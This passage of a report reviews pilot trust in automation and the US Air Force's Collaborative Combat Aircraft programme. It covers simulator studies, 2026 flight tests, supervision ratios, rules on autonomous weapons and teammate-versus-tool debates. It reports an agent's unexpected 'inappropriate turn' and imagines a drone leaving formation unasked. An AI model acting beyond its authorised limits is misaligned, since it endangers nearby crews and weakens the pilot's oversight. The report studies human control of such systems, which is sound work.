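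Donnot and colleagues worked out a cause for each event of under-trust or over-trust but published only examples, with design principles based on them. Some examples involve routes that were hard to fly or looked wrong to a pilot. The planner might include a tight diving turn without helping the pilot fly it, or send the aircraft over hills when a pilot would use the valley. Other examples involve information the pilot lacked. A pilot who forced an amber route might not realise that this was why no green one appeared. The planner also didn't show how far the aircraft could stray, or how late it could be, before the route stopped being safe.

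The last example probably explains over-trust best. A pilot who is 200 metres off a safe route may believe that the route still protects the aircraft, and the line on the screen looks the same as before. But a pilot may also fail to refresh the planner just because they are busy, and the classification counts that as over-trust too.

With four pilots, the percentages mean little, and Donnot and colleagues had no version with these faults fixed to compare the planner against. The study's strength is that engineers can learn from it what to change, which they couldn't learn from a trust score of 2.4.

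### Where the experiments agree and conflict

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Clearest effect | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 aviators | Reliability, 70% or 90% | Aviators delegated some jobs far more than others | Reliability or stated trust on use |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 aviators | Display and handover | Better comprehension with voluntary handover | Either factor on TOAST scores |
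| Pull-down study | 13 fighter pilots | Whether one CCA was faulty | More workload from the faulty CCA | Trust in the other three |
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 pilots, 14 novices | Accuracy of advice; extra task | Higher trust when the advice was good | CONS on performance |
| Donnot and colleagues | 4 fighter pilots | Threats during one mission | None tested | None tested |

The biggest apparent conflict between the studies is over reliability. It had no clear effect on the Army aviators' use of automation, but it had a large effect on trust and compliance in CAE's simulator, probably because reliability varied much more there. The aviators compared automation that was 70 and 90 per cent reliable, while Scielzo and Lin's participants went from advice that was always right to advice that was mostly wrong. The tablet also showed them after each decision whether the advice had been right. Pilots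 in combat seldom get such prompt feedback, because smoke over a target doesn't show whether it was a decoy, so they may take much longer to notice that a machine has become unreliable.

The same difference helps explain why questionnaire answers were related to behaviour in one experiment but not the other. If one machine is good and another is bad, most people will trust and use the good one more. Ranes and colleagues asked the harder question of whether aviators who trusted automation more would also use it more when the machines were much alike. A questionnaire may therefore help a buyer compare two very different designs, but to predict which pilots will switch off the chosen one, the buyer needs a record of what pilots do.

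Voluntary handover has the best support of any design recommendation here, at least for tasks that can wait a few seconds for the pilot's answer. The pilot may not have that long after a missile warning or when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The French results also show that asking for consent isn't enough if the pilot can't tell what following the system's advice involves.

The advice on transparency conflicts. Vogl and colleagues would hide the machine's reasoning during busy phases, while Donnot and colleagues would show the pilot more about the limits of its proposals. Donnot's French study had only four pilots, but it identified particular facts that they lacked. Vogl's Army experiment was larger, but its averages partly contradict its conclusion. It also concerned a different kind of information. A graph of the pilot's own workload takes attention and doesn't help with the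 next decision, whereas a mark showing that the aircraft has left the safe corridor takes only a glance and may change what the pilot does. A better experiment would give pilots the same automation with each of these displays, and include some automation errors to test which display helps pilots notice them.

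## Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight test

The US Air Force is now testing real versions of the CCAs that pilots commanded in simulators. These uncrewed jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed one in flight for the first time. Most public information about the tests comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers, who have released few figures.

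### Where the programme stands

By December 2026 the Air Force had ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The test versions are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, where the Y stands for prototype. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service wants the first aircraft in use around the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032. Executive Gov puts the planned fleet at 1,000. Later orders may include other designs. One candidate, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

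Both production designs have fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so in July, and the YFQ-42A followed with a shot from its internal bay, reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026). The targets were digital, so the tests could show that the aircraft released the missile safely and exchanged data with it, but not that the missile would have hit a manoeuvring enemy.

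The aircraft share a government-owned software standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It separates the autonomy software from the aircraft, so in principle one company's software can fly another company's jet. In February 2026 the Air Force announced it had validated the standard with several suppliers. In one test, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, following commands from an operator on the ground, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026).

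This makes the software easier to replace, but it complicates trust. A pilot who has flown beside an FQ-42 for a year may find the same aircraft running a different agent, and that year of experience would then be little help in predicting how it will behave.

F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The Air Force is also considering the F-16, F-15E and F-15EX. The F-22 suits the first CCAs because both specialise in air-to-air combat, but it is a difficult aircraft to start with. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* points out that the F-22's communications are older than the F-35's and that it must limit its radio emissions to stay hidden. The F-22 also has only one seat, so the pilot must manage the CCAs without help from another crew member.

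### The crash in April

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, destroying the aircraft but hurting nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to a fault in how the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Both affect how strongly the aircraft responds when a control surface moves. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design made for the CCA prototype. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying.

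On this account, an agent's poor tactical choice did not cause the crash. Mission software such as Sidekick decides where the aircraft should go, and the autopilot moves the controls to take it there. The distinction helps engineers find the fault, but it matters less to a pilot flying nearby, because a failure in either can put the drone in the wrong place. The explanation comes from the company that built the autopilot. Without a published total of flight hours, one crash can't show how reliable the aircraft is.

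### One F-22 and one drone

*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that crewed fighters flew alongside both CCAs during the summer of 2026 but did not control them. That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot sent what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software interpreted and carried out the orders, performing "dynamic" manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

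The Air Force has not published the orders, but an invented example shows how the pilot and the software divide the work. The pilot chooses the task, telling the drone to patrol an area and watch to the north. The software has to choose the route, height and speed, decide when to turn, and point the sensors. It may also have to change the route if another aircraft enters the area. These choices are at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale because the software acts without asking the pilot.

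In an earlier demonstration, announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 Avenger to fly between waypoints, follow patrol patterns and engage simulated threats, Air Force Times reports. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics drone that served as a stand-in.

*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, simulated tasks or autonomy software used in the October flight. Executive Gov's account and *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) do not state how many orders the pilot gave, how often the drone misread one, or whether someone on the ground could take over. The flight shows that an F-22 can pass orders to a CCA and that the CCA can act on them, but not whether the pilot could direct the CCA while fighting.

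Developmental and operational testers took part, along with the Experimental Operations Unit, which is working out how squadrons should use the aircraft. The Air Force plans to use the data for more software integration and developmental testing, so it evidently regards the flight as an early step. General Atomics also delivered an FQ-42A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September for regular test and evaluation. Airmen from Creech had already flown sorties with the Fury in an exercise to develop basic tactics and procedures. That work may reveal more about ordinary use than a single demonstration.

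### An inappropriate turn

The most detailed public account of supervising a CCA comes from Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one. In autumn 2025 he stood by during YFQ-42A test flights to take over from the agent if necessary. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, September 2026), he recalls that a keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler".

The agent's first task in live flight was to hold a height and speed while staying inside an area on the map, which meant working out which way to turn as it neared the edge. An ordinary autopilot could do this by following written rules. The agent made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he commanded it to a heading the team had planned beforehand to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which might have led to a mid-air collision.

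He doesn't say what was wrong with the turn or what engineers later found. The turn may have taken the aircraft towards the boundary or been a legitimate solution that the team hadn't foreseen. Intervening was sensible either way, because he had little to gain by letting the agent continue and an expert was on call to examine the problem afterwards.

Search concludes from these flights that a pilot who cancels every surprising action loses much of the benefit of having an agent, because the agent may have found a good solution that nobody expected. Pilots normally treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, and with conventional software they are usually right. He argues that if the Air Force won't give CCAs the freedom to act in unexpected ways, it should buy more remote-controlled drones and missiles instead.

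The argument is reasonable, but his flights don't provide an example of it. The one surprise he describes in detail was a turn he judged wrong. His example of a harmless surprise is hypothetical. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human wingman will adjust the route slightly, while an agent may stop following the boundary and cut across the area to cover more ground. We don't yet know whether agents produce enough good surprises in flight to justify tolerating the bad ones.

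### A manual for surprises

Search proposes an "agent manual" for any aircraft running the common software. The Air Force already has manuals organised by mission, such as those for flight testing and evacuating casualties by air. Air Combat Command has also drafted three volumes on flying CCAs. But Search says no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

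The manual would ask for several judgements before a mission:

1. How hard is each task for the agent? An agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to the same support mission in an irregular area. A human pilot would probably find the new mission harder than the new shape.
2. How likely is the agent to do the task properly? Simulators could produce a map of its reliability across different conditions.
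3. How closely does today's mission resemble the agent's training? Sensor data may be worse in combat, and a software update may have introduced a fault.
4. How often will the operator be free to give commands? The same task becomes riskier when the answer is once every few minutes.

The manual would then set out which risks a crew may accept, and instructors would teach from it. This is better than telling pilots to "expect the unexpected", which Search rejects as too vague. The second judgement is the hardest, because the simulator that supplies the probabilities may also have trained the agent. If the simulator misrepresents the aircraft, as the F-35 simulator did before the Eglin accident, the reliability map will contain the same error.

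Probability alone also can't tell the pilot when to intervene. Let *p* be the chance that a surprising action is a mistake, *M* the harm if the pilot leaves a mistake alone, and *G* the loss if the pilot cancels a good action. Cancelling is the better choice when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *M*)

Suppose the drone is close to another aircraft and a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as cancelling a good move. The pilot should then cancel any unexpected move with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake. If the drone is alone over the sea and the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The pilot may therefore be right to cancel a turn in the first situation and allow the same turn in the second. Search's reaction fits the first, because he was worried about a collision.

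### When there is no time to judge

A pilot in combat may not have time to weigh any of this. If a drone flying one nautical mile from its F-22 turns towards it and the two close at 150 metres per second, they will meet in about 12 seconds. If the pilot spends the first 10 looking at an enemy on the radar, only two seconds remain. According to the research behind Auto-GCAS, an alert pilot needs at least that long to begin a proper recovery. The pilot would have no time left to decide whether the turn was clever, send an order and wait for the drone to respond.

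Search recognises part of the problem. He writes that a pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give a drone only one command every five minutes, and that operators under stress will fall back on intuition and discard whatever they don't understand. He proposes training that intuition in advance, so the manual might work best as a set of decisions made on the ground, leaving the pilot only to recognise the situation in flight. A squadron could agree, for example, that pilots will cancel any unexpected drone action within two miles of a crewed aircraft and otherwise leave the drone alone unless it approaches a boundary.

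Such rules would sometimes cancel a good move, and someone would have to write them for situations nobody has met yet. Even a simple rule takes a few seconds to apply, so the most urgent cases would remain unsolved. Automatic limits like those that protect the X-62A are better suited to preventing collisions. The pilot's judgement is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether a drone that has left its patrol route is following something important.

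CCAs might also give pilots extra seconds to decide whether to strike. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) describes the hope that they will do this by drawing fire and extending the range of the pilot's sensors. The extra time matters legally as well as tactically, because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Even if the drones help in this way early in an engagement, they could demand too much of the pilot's attention once the fighting is close.

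### Tablet, switches or voice

Work on how pilots give orders to drones has so far concentrated on touchscreen tablets, according to Trevithick. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used one to direct an MQ-20 over Nevada. Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the work on the F-22, said such flights showed single-seat pilots commanding drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces", but it published no measurements of pilot workload.

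A General Atomics vice-president acknowledged that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, which credits The War Zone. His company had paid for the tablet flight, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. SlashGear presents the February 2026 demonstration as a move from the tablet to an interface called Bashi, but Bashi is software and could itself run on a tablet.

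The main choices have different strengths:

| Interface | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Shows a map and many possible orders | The pilot must look down and free a hand |
| HOTAS | Hands stay on the controls and eyes can stay outside | Few spare switches, so few orders |
| Voice | Leaves hands and eyes free | Noise, hard breathing under g and radio calls can interfere |

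To move a patrol area with a tablet, the pilot might select a drone, choose "patrol", draw the new area and confirm it. This resembles using the shared keypad that Willich and Edwards tested in the 1970s, on which changing a radio channel took about five seconds. Reaching for a tablet is harder under g, and a pilot wearing gloves can't find a touchscreen's controls by feel.

HOTAS could handle a few urgent orders, such as "return to me" or "attack the target I have selected". Adding more functions to the same switches would bring back the problem of buttons that do different things in different modes, and the pilot could also send an order to the wrong drone. Voice allows a larger vocabulary, and the Eurofighter Typhoon already accepts spoken commands for some routine functions. But an order to attack would need a readback, which takes time and might drown out a warning from another pilot.

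It seems most practical for crews to prepare detailed orders on a tablet before the flight or during a quiet transit, then start them with a switch or a short phrase. The published demonstrations don't compare tablets, switches and voice commands. To do that, testers would need to have the same pilots give the same orders by each method, and measure errors, time spent looking down and how well the pilots fought.

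Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the amount of information was already overwhelming operators, and that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it connected everything. He was describing military operators in general, so his remark isn't evidence that CCA pilots have failed a test. Still, a general responsible for buying the system considers the problem unsolved after the Air Force has ordered the aircraft.

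Cropsey compared the solution to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works for routine orders but is less convincing for deciding whether to fire, because a pilot may not have time to stop and look again at a confusing screen, as a phone user usually can. A simple display can also hide what the pilot most needs to know. If the software merges two uncertain sensor reports into one clean symbol, the pilot can decide quickly but may not know that the identification is doubtful.

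### How many drones one pilot can direct

Officials and companies have proposed ratios of between three and eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, but Trevithick reports that the Air Force's current expectation isn't clear. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. "Neglect time" is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and "interaction time" is how long the person needs to check it and give it new instructions. Then

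fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds (illustrative figures, not measurements from a CCA). After attending to one drone, the pilot has 60 seconds before that drone needs attention again, enough time to deal with four others. The fan-out is therefore 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

This assumes the pilot does nothing else. Each drone takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or a fifth of the pilot's time. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, the other half is enough for 2.5 drones, which in practice means two. If flying instead lengthens every interaction to 30 seconds, the formula gives three, but each drone then waits longer for its orders.

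The calculation can also run backwards, to find what the proposed ratios would require:

| Drones | Neglect time needed, full attention | Neglect time needed, half attention | Longest interaction if neglect time is 60 s, half attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 s | 75 s | 12 s |
| 5 | 60 s | 135 s | 7 s |
| 8 | 105 s | 225 s | 4 s |

The first two columns of times assume a 15-second interaction. If the pilot gives half their attention to eight drones, each drone must work alone for nearly four minutes, or the pilot must finish each interaction in about four seconds, which is less time than pilots needed to change a radio channel on the 1970s keypad.

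Search's estimates fit the formula. He says a person landing a drone with a joystick can handle one, because the neglect time is almost zero, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas might handle "potentially hundreds". At 15 seconds per interaction, 100 drones would each have to work alone for about 25 minutes between commands. If the pilot can give only one command every five minutes, each drone would wait 15 minutes between commands in a group of three, and 40 minutes in a group of eight.

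Even these figures are optimistic, because more than one drone can need help at once. If each of five drones needs attention a fifth of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it simultaneously about 26 per cent of the time. In combat these needs won't be independent, since one missile launch can affect every aircraft in the formation. The pilot also needs a moment to remember what each drone was doing.

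Group orders could let a pilot control more drones. If a single 15-second command sends four drones to patrol as a formation, the formation counts as one machine in the formula. The saving lasts until one of the four does something unexpected and the pilot has to deal with it separately. A ratio of eight drones to one pilot is therefore plausible when the drones need little supervision, but these figures don't support expecting it in a close fight.

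### Targets and weapons

Search expects that an agent may one day control a CCA from engine start to landing, except for selecting targets and using weapons. The main rules on those decisions are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The edition described here is from January 2023, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that it left the core of the earlier policy unchanged. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was in early September, so the wording may have changed.

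Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system can attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. All systems must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that this requirement doesn't mean constant control, and that the US government deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

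The Air Force has made a stricter promise for CCAs. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White says that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses the target and authorises the shot, and the software then flies into position and fires at a suitable moment:

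| Decision | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which target or specific group to attack | Person | The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Whether to release a weapon | Person | The Air Force's stated policy for CCAs |
| How to carry out the attack within set limits | Software | White's description of the firing sequence |

Whether the system counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on what "parameters" the pilot can set. If the pilot names one enemy aircraft, a person has clearly selected the target. If the pilot allows the drone to attack any hostile aircraft in an area for the next ten minutes, the software does much of the selecting, and the system starts to look autonomous.

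Groups of targets raise a similar difficulty. The directive lists a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific group. Suppose a pilot authorises an attack on a flight of four, which then splits up while two more fighters enter the area. The drone has to work out which four of the six aircraft were in the original flight. Just Security makes this argument using the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives, and recommends that the Pentagon define such groups more tightly.

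The restriction on CCAs is also partly a matter of policy. Just Security notes that some weapons can work fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to operate them that way. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although it requires senior officials to review most of them. The Air Force could therefore relax its promise without redesigning the aircraft. Other parts of the Pentagon show signs of interest in relaxing such limits. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

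Even under the current policy, software influences what the pilot chooses. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of a weapon system, along with the aircraft or missile that delivers the force. If a CCA's software detects 30 contacts and shows the pilot the four it considers most dangerous, the pilot makes the final choice but may never learn about the other 26.

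## Whether to call the machine a teammate

A CCA that turns towards a contact unprompted is, in that respect, more like a teammate than a tool. Researchers disagree about whether designers should treat such an aircraft as a teammate. Some want machines that do their share of the coordinating, while others think designers should build better tools and keep people in control of them. A recent proposal compares the pilot to the handler of a working dog.

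### Building a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with four things people need from each other when they work together. They must agree, often tacitly, to work together, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when priorities change. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

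Under the compact, anyone about to drop out has to tell the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital may ignore the usual rules of the road, but can switch on the hazard lights to warn people that the car is no longer predictable. Common ground also takes continual work. In an Army exercise the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still called one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether that person had noticed it.

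Applied to an uncrewed wingman, the ten challenges might look like this:

| Challenge | Example for an uncrewed wingman |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | It reports when it can no longer do its part |
| Adequate models | Its software tracks what the pilot is trying to do |
| Predictability | The pilot can anticipate its turns, and it can anticipate the pilot's |
| Directability | The pilot can change its limits during the flight |
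| Status and intentions | The display shows its current goal and next manoeuvre |
| Interpreting signals | Its software recognises that a long pause may mean the pilot is busy |
| Goal negotiation | It reports that two orders conflict and offers alternatives |
| Collaboration | Pilot and software revise a plan in steps |
| Attention management | Urgent messages get through and minor ones wait |
| Cost control | Coordinating with it takes little of the pilot's time |

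When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late. Klein and colleagues want the automation to signal that it is having trouble before it fails.

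Some of the challenges conflict, since software that adapts to its pilot may become harder for the pilot to predict. Klein and colleagues also concede that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact people make. At best, they thought, an agent might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing nuance. They were therefore setting a goal for designers, not claiming that machines had become colleagues.

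Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had set a simpler goal. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. A test crew could check both in an afternoon, but couldn't check goal negotiation that quickly.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies similar thinking to military command. It concludes that AI systems will increasingly need to work as teammates, but that people must direct and oversee them. It also acknowledges that people often do this badly, partly because designers give them poor displays. Its research recommendations include:

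- displays that let people understand and predict an AI system without flooding them with information
- better ways to judge when to rely on the system, and to study how trust changes and recovers after a failure
- training people and AI together, with rare and unexpected events in the simulator
- studies of how shifting tasks between person and machine affects workload and skill
- testing throughout a system's life, because its behaviour may drift as the software changes

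The report sorts its objectives into those for the next 1–5 years, 6–10 years and 11–15 years, but doesn't rank them by importance.

### What later work has answered

The most visible progress has been in directability, since an F-22 pilot has now directed a CCA in flight. How to detect misplaced trust and how much of its reasoning a machine should display remain open questions. Goal negotiation has made hardly any progress. Crews of the Army's experimental helicopter could correct the software's estimate of their task, but the software had no way to contest the correction.

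Some of Klein's co-authors later developed "coactive design". In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make interdependence central to this approach, meaning how person and machine depend on each other to do the work.

Much of the wider research is of little use to a CCA designer. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examines 54 experiments on human-AI teaming. Thirty-four paired one person with one AI. Games were the most common application, and only seven experiments concerned aviation, the military or space. In 18, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision, which is very different from leading a formation.

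Hughes and Habli sorted most of the experiments into five types of team, which differ in who leads, how members communicate and how much they depend on each other. They doubt that findings transfer reliably between the types. Their search covered only papers that used the phrase "human-AI team", so they probably missed military work that uses other terms, such as "manned-unmanned teaming".

Many papers also don't say who could see the AI's output. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and AI-supported collaboration and found that only 20 specified this. They chose the papers to cover varied settings, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. In a formation, who sees the output determines who could catch an error. A drone's status might appear only to the lead pilot, or also to the other pilots and a ground controller.

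### Building a better tool

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that human teamwork is the wrong model for these machines. He prefers the word "tele-bot" for a device that people control from a distance, even if it does much of the work automatically. By his account, a drone that can hold an orbit, follow waypoints and fly home is still a tele-bot.

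He has two main reasons that apply to aircraft. Computers are never legally or morally responsible for anything, but operators, designers and companies can be. He points out that pilots of highly automated fighters still think of themselves as in control and responsible for the mission. Neil Armstrong was in charge of the Moon landing despite all the automation aboard, and the Lunar Module "was not his partner".

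His other reason is that designers who copy human teammates neglect what computers do better. One team designed a rescue robot to describe its camera's view in text messages, when the operators could have learned more, and faster, from the picture itself. The equivalent for a CCA might be a spoken report of a turn, when a line on the map could show the whole planned route at a glance.

People can stay in control of a drone without flying it with a joystick. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Shneiderman's university laboratory (HCIL), presents a framework that combines high automation with high human control.

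The word "teammate" may also mislead people about the machine. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that people react badly when a robot presented as a teammate can't fill a human role. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Groom and Nass based this mainly on robots' lack of robust mental models and limited self-awareness. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that human-like robots can lead people to misuse them out of attachment, expect responsibility from them, and misjudge what they are for.

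A pilot might wrongly assume that a drone understands why a patrol matters, when it has only been given a boundary. The pilot might also expect it to stay close out of loyalty, or to feel responsible for checking its own work. These are reasonable expectations of a human wingman, and pilots have spent their careers learning to rely on them.

Shneiderman's examples fit a CCA less well on workload. He cites the Mars rovers as a good mix of automation and human control, but they have dozens of operators, while a fighter pilot may have several drones and an enemy to deal with. He also objects only to designers taking the teammate metaphor as their model, and is happy for users to call their computers teammates.

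### Handling it like a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks "user" is the wrong word for someone working with a system that nobody can fully predict. He proposes "handler", based on soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A dog's reasoning is hidden and it may disobey, but its handler has trained with it and knows what is likely to make it misbehave. Search, the Air Force test pilot, made a similar comparison after supervising a CCA.

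Wood takes his account of trust from the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish performance trust (whether someone or something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether they are sincere and ethical). People usually apply only performance trust to machines, but Wood argues that weapons raise moral questions too.

Suppose one targeting system hits 95 of every 100 vehicles it finds, even when civilians are nearby. Another hits 70, because it does not fire when civilians are close. The first system earns more performance trust, but a commander who has to obey the law of war has good reason to trust the second one more. A single trust score would not show the reason for that difference.

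Wood admits that calling the second system "ethical" is a little awkward. He also holds that machines only execute processes and don't act in the moral sense. So moral trust in a weapon is probably best understood as trust in the people who set and tested its limits.

Wood thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. He says handlers should be present while engineers train the AI, so that they can see its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. After a mission they should help to find faults and have a say in retraining. He notes that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about its behaviour. This example could also count against him, because the owner may trust the animal too much. Wood accepts that predicting behaviour also takes some technical knowledge.

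Wood bases his account of responsibility on the same comparison. A dog handler decides when to take off the muzzle, so the handler is responsible for what the dog does next. The handler of an AI system who is ordered to use it in the field must likewise judge whether that would be lawful, and hold back if it wouldn't be. Wood offers this as an answer to the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is accountable when an autonomous system does harm.

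He also says where the analogy fails:

- **Shared errors.** A dog's mistake stays with that dog, but networked software can spread one fault across many aircraft.
- **Causes.** Fear or frenzy can make a dog err. An AI may fail because of bad training data, a programming error or enemy jamming, so the handler has to watch for different signs.
- **Attachment.** Commanders want to be able to sacrifice a machine. Yet one bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.
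- **Sincerity.** A dog can be sincere with its handler. It isn't clear that an AI could be, and programmed signs of sincerity may ring false.

The soldier risked his life for a robot much simpler than a CCA, so avoiding the word "teammate" probably wouldn't prevent attachment. Wood suggests pairing each handler with an AI program that can move from one aircraft to another, so that the handler keeps the same partner if an aircraft is lost.

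Wood wants handlers to see these systems as teammates rather than tools, whether or not the systems are really agents. He thinks this will keep handlers alert to the machine's independence. Shneiderman fears that the word "teammate" will make people complacent, and neither of them tests how the word affects people.

The proposal is a philosophical sketch and would be hard to apply in a squadron. Few pilots could spend months watching engineers train an agent, and an update might change the behaviour they had learned to expect. A drone a mile away also gives its handler far fewer cues than a dog on a leash. Software does have one advantage over dogs, because a pilot who knows one copy of an agent knows something about every other copy.

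### A wingman leaves formation

Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading one uncrewed wingman and studying a distant contact on the radar. The drone turns away and descends without explanation. Two minutes later it passes dangerously close to another friendly aircraft, and the squadron investigates. Klein, Shneiderman and Wood don't discuss such a case, but their principles suggest different instructions:

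| | Team player | Tool under control | Handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drone should show | A warning before it leaves, with its reason and next move | Position, planned path and mode, with a clear way to recall it | Behaviour the pilot has learned to read; reasons help but aren't essential |
| What the pilot should do | Ask or redirect it, and update the shared plan | Take control and bring it back | Compare the turn with known habits, and recall it if something seems wrong |
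| What the investigator should ask | Which signal was missing, and who had an outdated picture? | Who designed, approved and operated it, and were the controls adequate? | Did the pilot know this agent well enough to release it in these conditions? |

Supporters of the team-player approach can reply to Shneiderman that a recall button is useless until the pilot notices the turn. This pilot was looking at the radar, so the drone had to get the pilot's attention. Supporters can also reply that teammates need not be equals. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that members of a human-AI team, like members of a human team, can differ in responsibility and authority.

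Shneiderman's best reply is that a warning and a map of the planned path are features of any good tool. Calling the drone a teammate adds nothing to them and could do harm here, because a pilot who trusts the drone's judgement may wait, assuming it has detected something important.

Wood can reply that both sides rely on messages getting through. The enemy may jam the radio, and a busy pilot may not have time to read an explanation. A pilot who has watched the agent fail in training could act on suspicion alone. But nobody has shown that such suspicions are accurate. Researchers could test this by showing handlers and other pilots recordings of an agent's flights, stopping each recording partway, and asking what the agent will do next.

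Shneiderman's answer seems the safest when a collision is possible. It is less satisfactory over a whole mission, because the pilot would have to watch the drone constantly. The signals that Klein and colleagues ask for would make the drone worth having.

### What the word doesn't decide

A dispute is probably about words if both sides can accept the requirement once it is written without the disputed word. Klein, Shneiderman and Wood could all accept "The aircraft must warn the pilot at least five seconds before leaving formation". Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the argument over "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick". An article in Communications of the ACM prefers "co-pilot", for a helper whose contribution is one part of the pilot's wider understanding, but an engineer can't work out from either word what to put on the display.

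The choice of word could still change how pilots behave. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups of pilots the same simulated drone, calling it a teammate for one group and a remotely operated aircraft for the other, and timing how long each group takes to order it back after an unexplained turn.

Someone must separately decide how much authority the drone has, including whether it may leave formation without asking and what it should do if it loses contact. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that a commander set the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine choose how to carry it out, as many Western armies already do with junior officers. They argue that direct control is too slow and needs a radio link that an enemy can disrupt.

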